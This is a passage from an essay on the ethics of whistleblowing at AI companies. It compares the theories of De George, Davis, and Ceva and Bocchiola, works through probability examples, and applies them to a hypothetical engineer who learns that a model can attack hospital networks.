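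An NDA also cannot cancel the claim to be warned that belongs to people who never signed it. If a model can attack hospitals, the employee and the company cannot agree to give up the patients' claim for them. An employee who breaks a promise of confidentiality for the patients' sake still has a reason to break as little of it as possible. The public's need to know about this danger does not release the employee from the promise to protect the method used to train the model.

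### Reporting as part of the job

Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, think the heroic picture of the lone dissenter has misled people. They define whistleblowing broadly enough to include authorised reports and reports by contractors and consultants. They argue that members have a duty to report as an ordinary part of how an organisation holds its members to account, while defying one's organisation as an individual can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they call the individual defiance approach "Extrema Ratio", or last resort, and the organisational accountability approach "Deontic", and they suggest using both.

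The argument for the duty starts from the idea that an organisation's members hold interdependent roles, each with certain powers for certain purposes. In *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media*, Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022) draw two duties from this. Members must use their powers for those purposes, and they must hold one another to account when something seems to have gone wrong. For example, a scholar who suspects a colleague of plagiarism may ask for an explanation, and the colleague owes one.

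Ceva and Mokrosinska's account suits uncertain risks rather well. An engineer who sees a worrying test result does not have to prove that a disaster is coming before asking why the release is still safe. This is a question rather than an accusation, and the manager owes the engineer a reasoned answer. It doesn't matter much that the company has broken no rule, because Ceva and Mokrosinska want members to uphold ideals that their institution's current practices fail to meet.

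They extend the duty to society as a whole, so authorities, campaign groups and journalists who receive a disclosure should act on it. The press has no special status, though it may happen to be best placed to act. Other considerations can override the duty, for example if publishing a fact immediately would endanger someone's life.

Jing (2023), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that the theory relies on organisations that are already transparent and working well. An AI developer whose managers ignore questions does not meet that condition, so the decision to disclose again depends on individual conscience. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, makes a related criticism of similar work on public office and argues that disclosure should remain a last resort. Ceva and Mokrosinska also write mainly about political institutions,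 whose officials hold power on the public's behalf. A company's managers mostly answer to its owners, so their argument applies best to developers that claim to be working for humanity.

### Vast but improbable harm

The simplest way to compare uncertain harms is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. A 50 percent chance of 60 deaths gives 30 expected deaths, a 1 percent chance of 10,000 gives 100, and a one-in-a-million chance of a billion gives 1,000.

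The last of these looks the most urgent, but its estimated probability is the least reliable. Hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, yet the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths at the first probability and one at the second. If expected deaths alone decided the matter, anyone with a frightening enough story could justify any disclosure. It seems better to count a threat as "substantial" only if its estimated probability rests on evidence that others can examine, such as a test result or an earlier incident.

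De George's fourth condition is hard to meet when experts disagree, because reasonable and impartial observers may disagree too. Failing to meet it removes the duty to go public but not the permission. The employee can sometimes meet it by making a narrower claim. Experts who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction may still agree that a particular model broke into a particular network.

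Further testing can also strengthen the evidence. Suppose one in ten models at some stage of development could carry out a certain attack, and a test flags 90 percent of those but also 20 percent of the harmless ones. After one positive result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or about 33 percent. A second positive result from an independent test with the same error rates raises it to about 69 percent. So asking a colleague to repeat the test may do more to justify a disclosure than further debate about the first result.

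Another reason to consult someone is that a mistaken disclosure becomes more likely as more people are able to make one. Suppose ten employees see the same ambiguous evidence, publication would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". But fear of retaliation discourages disclosure, and many witnesses of misconduct never report it, so it would be unfair to assume that a lone discloser is the one who got it wrong.

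### Warnings that do damage

None of De George's conditions concerns the harm that the disclosure itself might do. He had little need for such a condition, because telling drivers about the Pinto's fuel tank didn't help anyone set a car on fire. But the evidence that an AI model can plan a cyberattack may itself be a usable plan. Kumar and Santoro's *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017) requires the discloser to have a proper intent and the disclosure to be informative, truthful and supported by evidence. These requirements also appear to allow a well-meaning employee to publish the full plan.

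For AI, De George's list needs another condition: the disclosure should be likely to prevent more harm than it causes and should reveal no more than the warning requires.

Competition can make disclosure harder to justify. Competitors who learn that a model has a new ability also learn that the ability is achievable, which may be worth a good deal to them. If the warning delays one company, a less careful one may also release a similar model first. The risk of such a release deserves some weight when a rival is known to be close behind, but companies can raise it against every warning, so it cannot be decisive by itself. Davis would give it even less weight, because employees remain responsible for what their own work contributes, whatever a competitor does.

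### The engineer's decision

In the hypothetical case of the model that broke into a replica hospital network, an engineer who had helped train the model told a manager about the break-in, and the manager replied that the release would go ahead in a month. Suppose also that the company will publish the test result only on release day, and that the engineer has the test logs and estimates a 50 percent chance of a deadly attack.

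De George would not yet permit the engineer to go to the press, because the board has not heard the concern. But a company could prevent an employee from meeting his third condition, exhausting internal channels, in time by taking five weeks to reply. A channel is sensibly considered exhausted once it can no longer produce an answer before the harm occurs. The right-to-warn letter's fourth principle, which would protect going public after other processes have failed, should be read the same way.

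If the board refuses to act, the engineer is morally permitted to go public, but it is less clear that the engineer is obliged to. An impartial observer who read the logs would accept that the model can break in, but might not accept that releasing it is wrong. Publicity also has an uneven record, since leaks got Meta to act quickly but had hardly any effect on OpenAI.

Davis's answer depends almost entirely on whether the release is seriously wrong. If it is, the engineer has to speak, even if speaking is unlikely to work, because the engineer helped build the model. The contractor who ran the test contributed less to the model and so has a weaker duty, or none. De George's conditions favor a stronger duty for the contractor, who has the best evidence. On Ceva and Bocchiola's view, both are responsible for reporting the result, and the manager is responsible for giving reasons, not just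 saying that "the release will go ahead."

Changing the facts separates the theories further:

| Change to the case | De George | Davis | Ceva and Bocchiola |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 | Hard to justify going public unless the possible toll is enormous | A duty only if taking that risk is seriously wrong | Still a duty to ask for an explanation |
| The engineer has only heard about the test from a colleague | May go public after trying the board, but has no duty to | No duty without good grounds for the belief | A duty to ask about it inside the company |
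| A news story would almost certainly change nothing | May go public, but has no duty to | A duty, if the release is seriously wrong | Inside, a duty; in the press, praiseworthy at most |
| The model is harmless, but the company lies about the test | The conditions do not justify going public | A duty, if the lie is serious and the engineer's work supports it | A duty to report the lie inside the company |

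The second row shows a weakness in De George's list. He requires evidence for disclosure to be a duty but not for it to be permissible, so, read literally, his list allows an employee to publish a serious charge based on hearsay. Bok's demand for accuracy is a useful correction, especially in AI, where outsiders can rarely check a claim about an unreleased model.

Whether disclosure is justified depends as much on who receives it as on the evidence. De George's conditions were written for public disclosure, and a confidential report to the state attorney general does far less damage if it turns out to be mistaken. The engineer could therefore reasonably write to the attorney general and the board in the same week, and give the attorney general the logs if the office can keep them secure. An outside evaluator already working in the company could probably check the result faster than the attorney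 general or the board.

The engineer should give a reporter only a description of the result and the release plan, without the logs. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, or the engineer had no logs, telling a reporter even that much would be hard to defend while the board or the attorney general might still act in time.
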